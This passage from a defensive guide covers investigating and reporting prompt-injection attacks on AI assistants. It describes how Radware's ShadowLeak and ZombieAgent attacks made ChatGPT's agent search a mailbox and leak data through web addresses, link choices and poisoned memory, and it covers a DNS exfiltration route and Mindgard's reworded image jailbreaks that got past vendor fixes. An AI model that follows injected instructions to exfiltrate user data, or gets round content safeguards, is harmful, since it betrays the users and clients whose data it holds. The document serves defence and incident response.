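| Result of a mail search | Three emails, one with hidden text | Where the instructions came in |
| Result of a second mail search | Clients' addresses, which the employee had not asked for | What the model read |
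| A page request | A long string of letters and digits after the site's name | What left, and where it went |
| The answer | The correct due date | Nothing unusual |

A log of only the question and the answer would show an ordinary exchange. A log of only the first request would also not have included the data that the Reprompt attack later took from Copilot.

The customer may have no record of an attack. *ShadowLeak*, a report by the security company Radware, describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT in which the stolen data left directly from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's own network and browser monitoring could not detect it. Nothing appeared on the user's screen either. A firm that uses a hosted assistant should find out before an incident which tool calls the vendor logs, how long it keeps the logs and how to get a copy.

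### Tracing the entry point and the loss

The investigator starts from the first action that the employee didn't ask for, here the second mail search, and works back through everything the model had read by then. If several texts could be responsible, the firm can replay the task in a copy of the application with invented data and no outside connections, leaving out one text at a time. Each version needs several runs.

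The attack may have entered through an earlier conversation. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a report on a later attack on ChatGPT, describes a file whose instructions ended up in ChatGPT's memory after the user shared it once. In later chats, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each question.

To work out what was stolen, the firm lists what the assistant could reach, what it read and what it sent. Suppose its account could open 4,000 emails, it read 12 of them, and it sent out two clients' addresses. The firm can limit its warnings to those two clients only if its records cover every outgoing request. Without those records, it has to assume that everything in the 12 emails was sent out. If it also has no record of the tool results, which show which emails the assistant read, it has to assume the same of all 4,000.

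The string in the web address also needs decoding. In ShadowLeak, the agent encoded the data before sending it, so searching the traffic for the employee's name would have found nothing. The attacker may also have changed data, so the firm should compare memory, calendar entries and files with earlier copies. Radware altered a medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led to harmful advice.

### Closing the route and finding other victims

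Deleting the email removes one copy of the attack but leaves the route open. The firm should keep web search off until its code blocks the request that carried the data, then test the block with the invented client. It should also check whether the programs that receive the assistant's answers generate link previews. PromptArmor warns that the OpenClaw agent is exposed to leaks through these previews by default when people use it through Telegram. If the model read password-reset messages or access keys, the firm also has to cancel those resets and replace the keys.

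It then searches older logs for the sender, the destination, and the same sequence of actions, such as a mail search followed by a request to an unfamiliar site. The sequence is the most useful clue, because an attacker can reword an email to evade a keyword rule. The search should also cover colleagues' accounts, because Radware showed that an injected email could collect addresses from the inbox so that the attacker's server could send the same email to each of them.

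The attack also belongs in the test set, as a complete email with invented names in place of real ones, along with a few reworded versions. The application passes if no data reaches the outside address, regardless of the model's answer.

### Logs that hold personal data

A complete log contains copies of sick notes, invoices and clients' addresses from the mailbox, and an IT contractor who can't open the mailbox may be able to open the log. The firm should give few people access to the log, keep it where the assistant can't read it, and record who looks at it.

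Keeping less text reduces this risk but can ruin an investigation. If the log stores only a reference to each email, that reference is useless once someone deletes the email. A reasonable compromise is to keep full text for a month, and tool names, destinations and message references for a year. That still leaves gaps, because an instruction planted in memory can take effect long after the full text has been deleted.

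Investigators should read the log as plain text. A viewer that displays formatting could load the attacker's image and leak the data a second time, and an AI tool that summarises logs could follow the injected instruction.

### ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and the rule on links

Radware's ShadowLeak attack targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that browses the web for up to half an hour and can read a connected Gmail account. A planted email instructed the agent to find an employee's name and address in the mailbox and open a web address containing them. Early versions failed because the agent recognised the request as malicious. After several revisions, the attack worked every time in repeated tests. Radware says many variations of the email would have worked, so blocking that one text would have done little to stop the attack.

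Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. After the fix, ChatGPT could open web addresses only exactly as it had received them, so it could no longer add stolen data to the end of an address.

Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September, 23 days later. This time the attacker supplied many complete web addresses, and ChatGPT leaked the data through its choice of which ones to open, without breaking the new rule. Each choice carries only a few bits, but an agent that opens enough addresses can send a whole name.

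OpenAI fixed this on 16 December, 81 days after the report. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now opens links from emails only under certain conditions, such as when a link appears in a well-known public index. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the principle. A crawler with no access to users' conversations records addresses on the public web, and the agent automatically loads only addresses the crawler has already seen. For any other address, the agent looks for another site or the user gets a warning. OpenAI decided that a list of trusted sites wasn't enough, partly because a trusted site can redirect visitors elsewhere.

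The new rule is stronger because an address that contains a client's details is unlikely to be in the index already. But Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that small leaks through indexed addresses remain possible, and that OpenAI acknowledges this. He suggests letting the agent open each address only once per session. Under that limit, the agent's choices among 32 addresses could still carry about 119 bits, and an 11-digit phone number needs only 37. His suggestion would therefore make stealing a mailbox much harder, but it wouldn't do the same for a phone number.

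Rehberger also worries that some OpenAI products may not use the check. OpenAI first added a link check in December 2023, but he found that the macOS and iOS apps lacked it.

A rule on links also doesn't stop data from leaving by other routes. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a route out of the environment where ChatGPT runs code. The data travelled in domain name lookups, so ChatGPT didn't have to open a link. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February and that there was no evidence of malicious use.

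### The image prompt of 2026

In early May 2026, Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems, changed a word or two in a popular image prompt. ChatGPT then produced sexual and violent images that its safeguards should have blocked. According to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), OpenAI had apparently not answered Mindgard's report by 22 June, when Mindgard published its findings. OpenAI later told the BBC that it used multiple safeguards.

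Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, published on 14 July, reports that a minor variation of the prompt still worked after OpenAI's fix. Mindgard infers that OpenAI had only added a simple classifier. Mindgard can't see inside OpenAI's systems and it sells testing, but an earlier fix failed in a similar way. Mindgard reported another image jailbreak in January, and after OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, a modified prompt again produced objectionable images. Modified prompts also got past OpenAI's 2023 safeguard against persona prompts.

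Malwarebytes notes that OpenAI's documentation describes checks on both requests and finished images. The image check should have been more robust, since rewording a request does not change what a picture shows.

The prompt also worked on Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. Mindgard reported this on 12 June and lists only an automated reply before it published a month later. When Axios tested the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused (*Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026), but Mindgard said repeated attempts can eventually succeed. A few refusals are therefore weak evidence that a fix works.

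According to Analytics Insight, OpenAI was also working on a broader change that would have ChatGPT ask for the image when a request refers to one the user hasn't supplied, instead of generating something. This should be harder to evade by rewording than a filter for one prompt, but it would help only against jailbreaks that rely on a missing image.

The two cases differ in what the vendor could block. A program can recognise and stop a request to an unpublished web address, however the attacker words the email. In a jailbreak, the harmful material goes to the person who asked for it, in the same way as any ordinary answer, so the vendor can only judge the content, restrict users who keep trying, or remove the ability altogether. The school's tutor doesn't need to draw pictures, so the school can switch off image generation, which no prompt can turn back on.

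This difference also determines how an operator should test a fix. If the fix recognises a prompt, the operator should reword the prompt and try each version many times. If it restricts a channel, the operator should look for other information that can still pass through that channel, and then for other channels.

### Telling the vendor, the authorities and the people affected

The firm should tell the assistant's vendor immediately, because other customers may have the same flaw and the vendor may hold the only complete logs.

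If personal data has leaked, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may require further reports. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. An injection that made the assistant forward clients' addresses or alter a stored medical history is a breach. An injection that the model ignored is not a breach, and neither is a jailbreak whose answer contains no personal data.

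Under Article 33, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data must notify its data-protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, the organisation doesn't have to notify the authority but must still document what happened. For the mail assistant, that organisation is normally the building firm. The vendor processes data on the firm's behalf and must tell the firm about breaches without undue delay.

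The 72 hours start when the firm becomes aware of the breach, which European regulators take to mean being reasonably certain that it has affected personal data. If the alarm sounds at 4 p.m. on Friday and the investigator decodes the clients' addresses at 6 p.m., the firm has until 6 p.m. on Monday. It can report what it knows by then and add details later.

If the risk to people is high, Article 34 requires the firm to tell them too, in plain language and without undue delay. Data that the thief can't read, such as properly encrypted files, is exempt. The encoding in ShadowLeak would not qualify, because anyone can reverse it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches, within 96 hours, so firms should check the current text.

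### What vendors accept in their bug bounties

Vendors generally treat a jailbreak as a content problem and an injection that steals data as a security flaw. OpenAI's security bounty, which opened in 2023, excluded jailbreaks unless they also had a security impact on one of its services. In March 2026 OpenAI added a safety bounty that covers injections which hijack a user's agent or leak data, but not general jailbreaks. Google's reward programme for its AI products, launched in October 2025, pays for reports of data theft and unauthorised actions. Google asks people to report jailbreaks through the product's feedback tools instead. Anthropic, by contrast, pays for universal jailbreaks, but only in a few subjects where misuse could be catastrophic.

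A vulnerability report is more likely to succeed if it describes the attack's effect, such as fake data arriving at a test server, and how often the attack works. Radware submitted ZombieAgent through Bugcrowd, which handles reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd asked for more details within two hours and confirmed four days later that it could reproduce the attack. OpenAI released a fix 77 days after that, so an operator waiting for a vendor's fix should keep the affected connection switched off.
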